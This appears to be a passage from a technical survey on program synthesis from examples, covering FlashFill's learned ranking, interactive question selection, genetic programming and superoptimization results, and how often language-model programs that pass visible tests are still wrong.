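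Singh and Gulwani replaced the hand-written preferences with a learned score. It is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a piece, whether the text on either side of it is constant, and how common a pattern is. To train the weights, they took tasks with several examples each. They labelled a program correct if it fit all of a task's examples, and wrong if it fit one example but not all of them. For each example, the quantity to minimize was

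sign(highest score of a wrong program − highest score of a correct program).

The loss is 1 if a wrong program ranks first and −1 if a correct one does. The rest of the ranking doesn't affect it, because a user needs only one correct program. Smooth approximations replace the sign and the maximum in the loss so that gradient descent can adjust the weights.

The 175 tasks came from Microsoft's Excel team and help forums, and each had five examples. The table shows the results for 123 test tasks after training on the rest. The averages in the first row come from ten random splits of the tasks.

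| | Hand-written ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Tasks learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
| Tasks learned from at most two | 18 | 110 |
| Tasks not learned before the fifth example | 72 | 4 |

Both rankings ordered candidates from the same version spaces, so the number of spurious programs was the same for both. Because the order differed, the hand-written ranking would have given a wrong program on all 123 tasks if every user had stopped after one example, and the learned ranking on 32.

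The hand-written ranking looks better in Gulwani's own tests. One round of interaction was usually enough if the user began with an example of each input format, and no task took more than four. The two results are compatible because a round can include several examples, and some of Gulwani's tasks needed as many as ten examples in total.

The learned ranking works because people's spreadsheet tasks resemble one another. Users often want initials, last words or the text between two commas, and weights trained on about 50 tasks also worked on more than twice as many new ones. However, the tasks all came from the same sources, so a user with unusual data may need more examples.

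### Errors in rare formats

A ranking can put the right program first for most tasks and still choose programs that fail on uncommon rows. Singh and Gulwani count a program as correct if it fits a task's five examples, so a format that appears in none of the five cannot affect the result.

One of their tasks is to extract cities from addresses, starting with "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". Over a million ways of copying "Cambridge" fit this example. One program takes the third run of letters, which also works for Seattle but gives "Los" for Los Angeles and "San" for San Mateo. Copying the text between the first two commas gives the right city in all four rows. The wrong outputs look like ordinary text, and nothing in the spreadsheet marks them as errors.

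The mistake would be visible in half the rows of that sheet. Suppose instead that a user has 10,000 names, that one in 500 includes a middle name, and that FlashFill has chosen "copy word 2". The program gets about 20 surnames wrong. A user who checks 50 rows has a 90% chance of seeing none of these errors. Mayer and colleagues quote a warning about FlashFill from John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks: "there might be exceptions that you don't notice unless you examine the results".

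Gulwani's prototype could run all the programs in the version space on every row and highlight any cell for which two of them gave different outputs. After the first two surname examples, it would highlight "Grace Murray Hopper".

Highlighting helps little after one example, because the constant "Lovelace" still fits and disagrees with other programs on almost every row. It also misses errors that all the remaining programs share. After the third surname example, both remaining programs in the small language return "Beethoven" for "Ludwig van Beethoven". If the user wants "van Beethoven", the cell is wrong but is not highlighted.

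### Do people notice wrong outputs?

Mayer and colleagues tested two ways to help users choose between programs. Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from text files based on examples the user marks.

- In *program navigation*, the tool describes its top-ranked program in English. The user can click on part of the description to see up to five alternatives for that part.
- In *conversational clarification*, the tool compares the top-ranked program with up to ten alternatives and finds the first place in the user's file where two of them differ. It then asks which of two stretches of text to highlight, or neither. The answer becomes a new example.

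In their study, 29 people each extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. Each person used the basic interface for one file, program navigation for another and conversational clarification for the third. Before the study, the researchers chose 31 values in the files where mistakes were likely, and counted how many of these each person got wrong. They did not tell participants about their errors.

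People made fewer errors with conversational clarification than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). The evidence that program navigation reduced errors was weaker (p = 0.06). Neither took noticeably more time. Participants rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness and the program descriptions 4.2. Of the 29 participants, 27 used the questions and only 13 used the descriptions.

In the study, people who made more errors tended to be less confident in their results, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, p = 0.07). So they may have had some sense that a result was wrong, but they submitted it anyway. Conversational clarification also slightly raised people's confidence in the finished task, but not in running the same program on other files.

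The sample is small, and most participants could program. More than 50 other people quit the study before finishing. The error counts include the tasks they completed, but the people who find such tools hardest to use may have quit before completing any.

### Choosing the best question

Each question takes the user's time, so the system should choose questions that rule out many programs. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a language of nine different programs, each taking two numbers, x and y. One always returns 0, one always returns x and one always returns y. The other six compare two of the values 0, x and y, then return x if the comparison holds and y if it doesn't.

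Suppose the system asks for the output when x = −1 and y = 1. One program returns 0, four return −1 and four return 1. Whatever the user answers, at most four programs remain. But suppose the user wants the smaller of x and y, and the system always sets x to 0 and y to a positive number. The correct output is then always 0, so the user's answers never rule out the program that always returns 0, and the system never stops asking questions.

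A rule called *minimax branch* chooses the question whose worst possible answer leaves the fewest programs, or the least total probability if some programs are more likely than others. Applying it exactly requires checking every program, question and answer. Ji and colleagues' first method, SampleSy, draws a random sample of the remaining programs and uses a logic solver to find the question that best splits the sample. It stops only when all remaining programs give the same answer to every allowed question.

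Their second method, EpsSy, asks fewer questions, at a small risk of error. It takes another synthesizer's best guess and asks the user questions on which many of the sampled programs disagree with that guess. If the guess matches the user's answers to enough of these questions, EpsSy returns it. EpsSy also stops if nearly all the sampled programs behave the same way.

They tested both methods on 166 tasks with simulated users who always answered correctly. For comparison, a third method picked at random from the questions on which at least two remaining programs gave different outputs.

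| | String tasks | Program repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of programs in the space | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| Questions with random choice | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| Questions with SampleSy | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Questions with EpsSy | 2.9 | 6.5 |

EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.60% of cases. SampleSy chose good questions even from small samples. With 20 sampled programs, it needed 0.5% more questions on the string tasks and 3.6% more on the repair tasks than with up to 5,000 programs.

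The string tasks had far larger program spaces than the repair tasks but needed fewer questions. One reason is that a string task ends when the remaining programs agree on a fixed list of rows, 46 on average, while a repair task ends only when they agree on every possible input. The size of the program space alone is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a user needs. That number depends on which inputs matter and how the programs differ on them, as the teaching dimension would suggest.

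*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020), from Microsoft, addresses the same problem. It shows that finding the most useful question is hard in general, and also uses a greedy method.

### What the choice of example reveals

A system can also learn from the user's choice of example. Suppose a sheet contains only "Ada Lovelace" and "Grace Murray Hopper", and the system has three candidate programs. One copies the last word, one copies the second word, and one copies the last six letters. The user gives "Ada Lovelace" → "Lovelace". This rules out the program that copies the last six letters, but the other two both fit.

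A helpful user who wanted the second word would probably have chosen the other row, because "Grace Murray Hopper" → "Murray" fits only that program. A user who wanted the last word could not have singled out that program by choosing the other row, because "Grace Murray Hopper" → "Hopper" also fits a program that returns the last six letters. The choice of "Ada Lovelace" is therefore evidence that the user wanted the last word.

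Suppose users choose each row with a probability inversely proportional to the number of programs that would fit the resulting example. A user who wants to extract the last word then chooses "Ada Lovelace" half the time, and one who wants the second word chooses it a third of the time. If the two programs were equally likely at first, the probability that the user wants the last word after choosing "Ada Lovelace" is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

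The inference fails if the user filled in the first row without looking at the others. In all three of Singh and Gulwani's example spreadsheets, the user filled in only the first row.

### Asking about behavior instead of rows

To answer any of these questions, the user must give the output for a particular input, and may get it wrong if the input is complicated. The questions also usually cover only the data at hand. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead ask multiple-choice questions about how the program should behave in a described situation.

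In their main example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and she edits one photo to show this. Four of the programs that fit blur everyone except Alice, everyone who isn't smiling, everyone who isn't blonde, and everyone who isn't on the far left. Their tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of three people:

- Alice is blonde and smiling, and is not on the far left.
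- Person X is smiling and on the far left, but is not blonde.
- Person Y is blonde, but is not smiling or on the far left.

It then asks who should remain unblurred, and the answer distinguishes all four programs. "Only Alice" selects the first program, "Alice and X" the second, and "Alice and Y" the third. "None of the above" selects the fourth, which would leave only X unblurred.

Socrates chooses a question by weighing how simple it is against the share of programs that even the least helpful answer would rule out. That share is three quarters here and five ninths for the first question in Ji and colleagues' example.

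Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on editing and searching images and on transforming tables and JSON files. Socrates found the intended program on every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them. People also answered its questions 38% more accurately. It is guaranteed to find the intended program only if that program is among the initial candidates and every answer is correct.

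### Language models

FlashFill's language is small enough that it can list every program that fits the user's examples. A language model can propose programs in a general language such as Python, where no such list is possible. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) combines a language model with a method for choosing questions.

The model writes about 100 Python programs for each task. The system runs them on a fixed set of sampled inputs and groups programs that give identical outputs. It weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its programs before any questions. The system then asks for the correct output on the input expected to give the most information, and discards programs whose outputs differ from the answer. When one group has more than half of the remaining weight, the system returns a program from that group.

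Chan and Cotterell prove that the exact version of this method returns the wrong group if and only if some wrong group started with more weight than the correct one and gave the right output on every question asked. The weights thus play the same role as FlashFill's ranking, and the method is only as reliable as the model's estimates of which programs are likely.

The method was tested on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. A separate tool searched for inputs on which the returned program differed from the hidden function, so the scores measure behavior beyond the examples. The baseline was a language model that chose its own questions and decided when to stop. Each run started with ten examples and could use up to 30.

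| Model | Correct when the model chose the questions | Correct with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |

Two other models, from the Llama family, also improved. Even so, between 34% and 63% of runs ended with a wrong program, depending on the model. Another 13% to 49% failed without accepting a wrong program, because none of the sampled programs fit the examples. The models were overconfident, and the group that started with the most weight was correct far less often than its weight implied.

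These are open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a leading model would make the same mistakes.

Chan and Cotterell also varied the number of sampled inputs that define the groups, from 2 to 256. With only a few inputs, correct and spurious programs often fell into the same group, and the returned program was frequently wrong even though it matched the hidden function on all of those inputs. With more inputs, fewer runs settled on the correct group, but the runs that did returned much more reliable programs.

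Their error bound gives a reason. It is the length bound from the section on mathematical results, with the program's probability under the model replacing its length. If a program with a probability of one in a billion matches the hidden function on 256 sampled inputs, its error rate is at most about 10%, with 99% confidence. However, the user gives the output for only a few of those inputs, and the system infers the rest from the group it has chosen. If it has chosen the wrong group, the bound does not apply.

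## Held-out tests of programs found by evolution and random search

FlashFill users type a few examples and can look over the results. Genetic programming researchers often supply 50 to 200 examples, run the search, and then test the program it returns on a larger held-out set.

In each generation, a genetic programming system runs its population of programs on the tests, chooses some that did well as parents, and alters their code to make new programs. PushGP, a widely studied system, evolves programs in the Push language. Any sequence of Push instructions is a valid program, so random changes never produce code that cannot run.

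### A third of the programs failed

Helmuth (2015) introduced a suite of 29 benchmark problems taken from introductory programming homework. A run counts as a success only if its program makes no errors on the training examples or on a withheld set.

In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (2017), Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues re-examined the programs that PushGP had found for this suite in 100 runs per problem. The runs had produced 899 programs that passed all their training tests, covering 24 of the problems, and 35% of these programs failed on the unseen tests.

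On the unseen tests, none of the eight programs for a problem called Count Odds failed, but all 14 for Super Anagrams did. A Super Anagrams program must decide whether every letter of one word also occurs in another, so its answer is always yes or no. Helmuth and Kelly (2021), in *PSB2*, note that programs for the suite's yes-or-no problems often fail on unseen data, even when quite different genetic programming systems produce them. They attribute this to how easily a program can be right for the wrong reasons when there are only two possible answers.

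Evolution can produce a program that passes every training test without containing the general rule. It can start from a crude rule that is usually right and add exceptions for the training cases that rule gets wrong. Random guessing, by contrast, would pass 100 yes-or-no tests only about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

### Deleting code that the tests do not need

Evolved programs usually contain instructions that have no effect on the test results. To remove them, Helmuth and colleagues delete a few random pieces of the program and run the rest on the training tests. If every result is unchanged, they keep the shorter program. Otherwise, they put the pieces back. Repeating this 10,000 times takes about as much computation as ten generations of evolution.

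The procedure can change what a program does on inputs outside the training set. For example, a program might compute the right answer and then corrupt it in a situation that never occurs in training. Deleting the harmful step doesn't change the program's results on the training cases, so the procedure keeps the deletion and the program becomes correct. Algebraic simplification could not repair such a program because it replaces code only with strictly equivalent code.

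Helmuth and colleagues shortened each program 100 times with each of five variants of the procedure. Of the shortened versions of programs that had failed the unseen tests, 34% passed. A little over 1% of the shortened versions failed when the original program had passed. Overall, the share that passed rose from 65% to 76%.

Deleting code can also harm a program, because the training tests may not exercise code that the program needs. PushGP had found six programs for the Double Letters problem. Shortening did not harm five of them, but with one variant of the procedure, only 37 of the 100 shortened versions of the sixth still passed the unseen tests.

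Most of the repaired programs were short, with fewer than about 25 instructions and blocks. This fits the earlier mathematical result that, for a given number of tests, shorter programs get a better guarantee. Some of the link between shortness and correctness may come from the problems themselves, since an easy problem has a short solution and PushGP is more likely to get it right. The repairs are better evidence because they compare versions of the same program. However, of the five variants, the one that produced the smallest programs had the worst average rank on unseen tests. The differences between variants were not statistically significant.

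### The second benchmark suite

Helmuth and Kelly designed PSB2, a harder suite of 25 problems, with these failures in mind. Only one problem has a yes-or-no answer. Every problem has 200 training cases, including hand-chosen edge cases such as extreme or empty inputs, and 2,000 unseen cases. Each run is limited to 60 million program executions. In their own experiments, Helmuth and Kelly used this budget for 300 generations of 1,000 programs, so a run could try up to 300,000 programs on all the training cases. They ran PushGP 100 times on each problem and shortened every program that passed the training cases before trying it on the unseen ones.

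The counts in this table follow from the successes and pass rates that they report.

| Problem | Programs that passed all training cases | Of these, failed on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (check the length of a message) | 42 | 11 |
| Middle Character | 66 | 9 |
| GCD (greatest common divisor) | 12 | 4 |
| Bouncing Balls | 2 | 2 |
| Fizz Buzz | 26 | 1 |
| Substitution Cipher | 61 | 1 |
| Eight other problems | 75 | 0 |
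| Total | 284 | 28 |

About 10% of the programs that passed the training cases were therefore wrong, compared with 24% of the shortened programs in the older suite. The larger and better-chosen training sets may have helped, but the problems also changed, so comparing the two figures does not show how much the tests helped. Of the 2,500 runs, 2,216 found no program that passed the training cases, while only 28 ended with a wrong program that passed them. The other 256 ended with a program that also passed the held-out tests.

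Hernandez, Saini and colleagues used the same problems with a broader search in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025). Their version of PushGP tests each generation on a quarter of the training cases and runs for 1,200 generations, so it can try up to 1.2 million programs with the same number of executions. It found at least one successful program for 17 problems, compared with 13 in Helmuth and Kelly's experiments. The number of successful runs out of 100 rose from 25 to 82 on Fizz Buzz and from 31 to 56 on Twitter.

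So a fourfold increase in breadth went together with more correct programs. It may also have produced more spurious ones, but Hernandez and colleagues count only runs that passed both the training and the unseen cases, so we can't tell from their results whether the other runs returned a spurious program or nothing.

They also repeated the experiment with 50 training cases instead of 200. The number of problems solved fell from 17 to 14. Successes fell from 19 to 6 on Find Pair but rose slightly on Fuel Cost and Substitution Cipher. A smaller test set lets more spurious programs through and gives evolution less information about which parents are promising. The effects of these two problems can't be distinguished from the success counts alone.

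### What unseen cases from the same generator miss

On the GCD problem, a large set of unseen cases can catch an error that a smaller set of tests can miss. Suppose a program finds the largest common divisor up to 100 and ignores anything larger. If the two inputs are uniformly random numbers up to a million, their greatest common divisor exceeds 100 about 0.6% of the time. The program would then pass 200 random tests with a probability of about 30%, but it would pass 2,000 more only about five times in a million.

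Suppose instead that a program fails only when its two inputs are equal. This happens once in a million random pairs, so the program would pass all 2,000 unseen tests 99.8% of the time. Only a hand-chosen edge case is likely to reveal the mistake. The dataset's page, *PSB2*, suggests that each run should train on all the edge cases and take its unseen tests from the random cases. This strengthens the training set, but leaves the final check without any inputs chosen because programs tend to fail on them.

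If the designers overlooked a kind of edge case, it will be missing from the hand-chosen tests and rare in both random sets. The 10% figure is therefore a lower estimate of the share of wrong programs. If a single program is chosen before anyone sees its results on the unseen tests, and it then passes 2,000 of them in a row, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs from the same generator is below about 0.15%.

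### Random tests against counterexamples

*Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, by Błądek, Krawiec and Swan, uses evolution as the search in a CEGIS loop. A logic solver verifies the programs, and its counterexamples are added to a test set that starts empty. The paper compares this with the same search using random inputs instead of counterexamples. The solver decided when a program was correct in both versions, so neither could return a program that violated the specification. The experiment measures how well each kind of test guides the search.

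Błądek and colleagues used populations of 500 programs, 25 runs per problem and a limit of one hour per run. The programs worked on integers, for tasks such as finding a median or deciding whether numbers are in ascending order. The researchers ranked 28 configurations of the two methods by how often each found a correct program. The best configuration with counterexamples had an average rank of 4.6, and the best with random tests had 16.6.

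One task shows why random inputs are poor at catching incorrect programs. The program must return 1 if its three arguments form an arithmetic series, such as 2, 5, 8, and 0 otherwise. The random tests took each argument from −100 to 100, and only about one such triple in 400 forms a series. A program that always returns 0 would pass 200 random tests about 61% of the time. A solver can reject it with one triple, such as 1, 2, 3.

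On the integer problems, the search did better when it sent the solver every program that passed at least 75% of the current tests than when it sent only those that passed all of them, even though a program that fails a test cannot be correct. Błądek and colleagues suggest that waiting for a perfect score leaves evolution with too few tests for long periods. Sending every program to the solver worked less well than using the 75% threshold, probably because it filled the test set with near-duplicates that outweighed the useful tests. The test set grew ten to a hundred times as large as when the search waited for a perfect score.

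Błądek and colleagues had to write a formal specification for each of their 13 string problems, which are based on tasks that others had defined only by examples. They also restricted the programs to operations that the solver understands. The solver took between 0.03 and 0.35 seconds per program on average, depending on the configuration, and occasionally as long as 30 seconds. Evolution was not necessary for the integer problems, because two exact synthesizers solved every one in under two seconds. On the string problems, one of these synthesizers found only two of the 13 programs, while the evolutionary configurations succeeded in 54% to 82% of runs on average.

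### Evolving faster versions of working code

Genetic improvement starts from a working program and searches for a better version, usually a faster one. As in superoptimization, the original program supplies the correct output for any test, but the two versions are often too large to prove equivalent.

Schulte, Dorn and colleagues (2014), in *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy*, used evolutionary search to reduce the energy use of compiled programs. Their search deletes, copies and swaps lines of assembly code, rejects any version that changes the output on a training workload, and favors versions that use less energy. It cut energy use by 20% on average on a standard set of benchmarks. The evolved programs kept their behavior on the workloads they had evolved for, but some failed on a larger held-out test suite. Code that only other workloads use can be removed without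 changing the output on the training workload, and removing it often saves energy. The search therefore favors incorrect programs that lack this code, much as a search for the fastest code favors programs that skip a rare case.

A more recent experiment checked much more than the output but had no held-out tests. *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter* (2025) describes a search for faster versions of an interpreter, a program that executes other programs. This one performs simple arithmetic on 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers at a time. Each run of the search tried about 100,000 altered versions, or mutants. The tests were four short arithmetic programs with 64 input pairs each, 256 pairs in total. Half of them forced a division by zero, which the interpreter must treat as giving 0, and others produced results at the limits of the 8-bit range.

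The test system also surrounded the interpreter's data with blocks of memory that the mutants could not access, filled unused space with a known pattern, and checked afterwards that the pattern was intact. In five runs on a 114-line version of the code, 190,522 mutants reached these tests.

| Result | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 78,435 | 41% |
| Gave at least one wrong answer | 72,034 | 38% |
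| Broke the rules of memory access | 29,343 | 15% |
| Changed registers that should have stayed the same | 6,469 | 3% |
| Failed in other ways | 4,241 | 2% |

A test that compared only final outputs could have accepted some of the mutants that changed other registers. A larger program that later used one of those registers would get a wrong value.

All the runs ended with the same three edits, which reduced the number of executed instructions by about 2%. The evidence that these edits are correct comes from reasoning about the code. Two of them disable a step that clears the upper half of a 16-bit number before a multiplication. The interpreter keeps only the lowest 8 bits of the product, which depend only on the lowest 8 bits of the two factors, so the step was unnecessary. The third edit changes a check for whether an operation's code number is equal to division's into a check for whether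 it is greater than or equal to division's. Division has the highest code number, so the two checks give the same result. If a programmer later added an operation with a higher number, the edited interpreter would treat it as division.

An exhaustive check of single operations would also have been quick. Two 8-bit inputs can take 65,536 pairs of values, which fill 1,024 batches of 64. The existing tests ran four batches in about five milliseconds, so at that speed all the pairs would take a little over a second. Running this check on every mutant would be wasteful, but it would be easy to run on the winning one.

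In earlier work on the same interpreter, some mutants passed all their tests but crashed when recompiled with different settings. In some cases, the cause was an operation whose result C++ leaves undefined. The compiler removed the operation when its optimizations were on, but the program crashed when they were off. The newer experiment therefore compiles and tests each mutant with and without optimizations. More generally, held-out inputs cannot be relied on to reveal a fault that depends on the compiler or machine if every test uses the same ones.

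### Floating-point code in STOKE

Floating-point numbers represent real numbers with a limited number of digits, so most calculations with them involve rounding. Two formulas that are equal in ordinary algebra may give slightly different results. A superoptimizer that required identical results would reject many useful rewrites.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken extended STOKE to floating-point code in *Stochastic Optimization of Floating-Point Programs with Tunable Precision* (2014). The user limits how much a rewrite's result may differ from the original's, measured in units in the last place. One unit is roughly the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers. Verification methods of the time could not handle most of the rewrites, because the rules for floating-point instructions are complicated and a proof would have to bound the accumulated rounding error for every input.

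They replaced the proof with another random search, which keeps the rewrite fixed and changes the input, tending to move towards inputs on which the rewrite and the original differ more. With unlimited time, this search would eventually find the largest error. In a limited time it may miss it, so if every error found is within the user's limit, that is evidence but not proof that the rewrite always stays within the limit.

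The evidence is better when errors change gradually. For example, a short polynomial may approximate the sine function well near zero but drift away from it further out. Each step outwards increases the error, which leads the search to the worst inputs. An error at an isolated input gives no such guidance, because the rewrite is correct on the neighboring inputs.

In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, Schaap (2022) gave STOKE three small C functions and relied on randomly generated tests, without a proof. One function was a floating-point version of signum, the sign function from Massalin's experiments. STOKE produced a rewrite in each of five attempts, but all five were wrong at zero, where one returned −1 and the others returned 1.

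If the tests draw all 64-bit patterns with equal probability, they hit one of the two floating-point representations of zero on average once in 2⁶³ draws. All five rewrites would therefore have passed a fresh set of tests from the same generator. Massalin's hand-picked tests included 0, so they would have exposed the errors. Schaap found no significant difference in speed between the rewrites and the compiler's code.

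Another of the functions adds up a given number of evenly spaced values. STOKE found a rewrite for it only once, and that rewrite could run forever. Schaap attributes this to rounding, since adding a small floating-point number to a large one may leave the large one unchanged. The printed code suggests a simpler cause, because its loop ends only when a counter equals 1. The counter starts at 0, changes to the requested number of values on the first pass, and then stays there. The loop therefore never ends if the user asks for two or more values, and if the user asks for one, the code adds the starting value twice instead of once.

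As printed, the rewrite is wrong for almost every useful input. It is correct when the requested number is zero or negative, because both versions then skip the loop and return 0. A random 32-bit integer is zero or negative half the time, and when it is positive, it is usually in the hundreds of millions or more. Schaap reports that STOKE's test generator has trouble with long loops, probably because it treats a loop as infinite after a certain number of passes. If it discarded inputs that caused long loops, almost all the remaining tests would have skipped the loop. This would explain how the rewrite could pass its tests and why more tests from that generator would not have helped.

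Five attempts on each of three functions are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and Schaap chose signum partly for its awkward special cases. But the generator left out the inputs that would have exposed the wrong programs, so even a search that tried few candidates could have returned them.

### Recovering obfuscated code

Software companies and malware writers sometimes disguise their code to make it hard to analyze. For example, they may replace x + y with (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), which always gives the same result, and then disguise each part of the new expression. An analyst can run the disguised code on random inputs and search for a short formula with the same outputs, without reading the code itself.

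Blazytko, Contag and colleagues (2017) do this in *Syntia* with a random tree search. The search extends partial formulas, favoring those whose completed versions come closest to the observed outputs. It recovered 489 of 500 randomly generated expressions after obfuscation. Menguy, Bardin and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Local Black-Box Deobfuscation*, argue that small changes to a formula affect its outputs too erratically for this kind of search. Their tool, Xyntia, instead makes repeated local changes to a complete formula and succeeds more often, especially when time is short.

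A solver can sometimes prove that the recovered formula is equivalent to the disguised code. But expressions that mix arithmetic with bitwise operations are hard for solvers. If a proof attempt times out, equivalence remains undecided, and the formula should be counted as neither correct nor spurious.

Random samples suit these tasks fairly well because a short formula without conditions usually differs from a wrong one on a large share of inputs. Menguy and colleagues propose protections against the analysis that remove this advantage, including one that merges several operations into a single piece of code and uses conditions to choose among them. Suppose the code adds x and y unless a third, 32-bit input equals a secret value, in which case it multiplies them. A hundred random samples would include the secret value about once in 43 million attempts. The analyst's search would return "x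 + y", which would almost certainly pass a test on another hundred samples.

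## Language models that sample many programs against tests

Genetic programming starts with random code and may try hundreds of thousands of candidates before one works. A language model trained on human-written code can often produce a working program from an English description on its first attempt. Its output is partly random, so repeating the request usually gives a different program. In repeated sampling, a system generates many programs for the same task, runs each on the task's visible tests, discards those that fail and submits one of the rest.

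The programs sampled from a language model are a very different mixture from those in an enumerative search. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a task, of which 400 are correct, 550 fail on half of all inputs and 50 fail on 1% of inputs. Ten random tests remove nearly all of the 550 but leave an average of 45 of the 50, so about 90% of the survivors are correct. An enumerative search over a trillion programs might instead leave hundreds of wrong survivors and one correct program. However, the errors that remain in the model's programs are hard to find, because nearly all of the wrong survivors fail on only 1% of inputs.

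In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined ten programs that had passed the standard tests for short Python tasks but failed a larger set of tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to integers. The standard tests contained only integers, so the conversion made no difference. Another program failed on an empty list, and another was too slow on large inputs.

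Weaker models may make cruder mistakes. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that wrong contest solutions from two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, tended to fail many tests, so almost any test was as useful as another.

Different samples can also share a mistake. One task in a software repair benchmark is to patch Django, a Python framework for websites, so that it converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion. All 25 passed the original tests, in which every password was already text.

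### Early measurements

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, sampled programs on a large scale and filtered them. High-quality contest tests were hard to obtain, so the researchers generated more by altering existing inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that 62% of accepted solutions were wrong before the researchers added these tests and filtered the problems, and 4% afterwards. It also notes that drawing fewer samples tends to lower this rate.

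A year later, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks. A language model writes some new inputs, a program alters them to make more, and a reference solution supplies the correct outputs. According to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task from 10 to 784 for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, and from 3 to 105 for MBPP, a similar benchmark.

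Researchers often score models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that scoring the same programs with the EvalPlus tests lowered pass@k by up to 19 to 29%, depending on k, across 26 models, and changed the models' ranking.

### Why accuracy has a cap

Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, and f the probability that a wrong sample passes the visible tests. Assume for now that correct programs always pass. Each draw then gives a correct program with probability p and a spurious one with probability f(1 − p), so it passes with probability

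s = p + f(1 − p).

A failed draw does not change these probabilities for the next one. Whenever the first passing program appears, it is therefore correct with probability p/s. The chance that at least one of N samples passes is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, so the chance of submitting a correct program is

S(N) = (p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N increases, this approaches p/s but never exceeds it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version that allows tests to reject some correct programs and also covers choosing at random among all the programs that pass.

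Suppose p is 10% and f is 2%. Then s is 11.8%, and the cap is 0.1/0.118, or about 85%. Ten samples give a correct submission 61% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. With 100 samples, the figures are 85% and 15%, and more samples would not change them. Better tests that reduced f to 0.2% would raise the cap to 98%.

Each program sampled from the same model is equally likely to be correct, so drawing more samples does not change the odds that a passing program is correct. More samples produce more false acceptances on a task only because the system more often finds a program that passes. In the earlier calculation for enumerative search, the odds got worse because enlarging the program space added wrong programs while the number of correct ones stayed at one. With sampling, the odds stay the same only if the system chooses among the passing programs at random. If it chose the fastest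 instead, drawing more samples could make the accepted program more likely to be wrong.

### More samples on a mixture of tasks

Across many tasks, the share of submissions that are wrong can rise with the number of samples. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 50%, and half are hard, with p = 0.1%. A wrong program passes the tests 2% of the time on both kinds of task.

| Samples per task | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission | Share of submissions that are wrong |
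|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.5% | 73% | 6% |
| 10 | 49% | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| 100 | 51% | 43% | 6% | 46% |

Ten samples solve nearly all the easy tasks. After that, almost every new submission is for a hard task, where about 95% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong.

The best number of samples depends on how harmful a wrong program is. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4, three samples are best in this example, with an average value of 0.28 per task. Ten samples reduce the average to 0.09, and 100 reduce it to −1.2, which is worse than submitting nothing.

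Stroebl and colleagues ran this experiment on HumanEval. They drew 200 programs per task, used the original tests as the filter, and judged the submissions with the EvalPlus tests. They kept the tests fixed as the number of samples grew, so the experiment directly tests whether a longer search causes more false acceptances. The share of wrong submissions rose, for the same reason as in the table: HumanEval tasks tend to be either very easy or very hard for a given model. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models compared.

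The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

Long searches can still help when wrong programs rarely pass. Iyengar used up to 10,000 samples for each of 140 contest tasks from CodeContests, the dataset built for AlphaCode, and filtered them with the public tests. As the budget rose from 4 to 256 units per task, where one unit covers one sample from a model with eight billion parameters, the share of tasks with a correct submission rose from 2.9% to 15.3%. Most tasks remained unsolved, but wrong programs from these models rarely passed the public tests. If no wrong program that the model writes can pass a task's tests, f is zero for that task and there is no cap.

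### Do stronger models have fewer false acceptances?

Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the original tests are more likely to be wrong if they come from weaker models. This seems to conflict with Iyengar's finding that wrong programs are more likely to pass if they come from stronger models. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models it rose closely with model accuracy (rank correlation 0.97).

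Both can be true because the percentages are calculated from different groups. The next table combines Iyengar's two pass rates with invented accuracy figures.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that are correct (invented) | 5% | 87% |
| Wrong samples that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| All samples that are wrong and pass | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Passing samples that are wrong | 22% | 4.4% |

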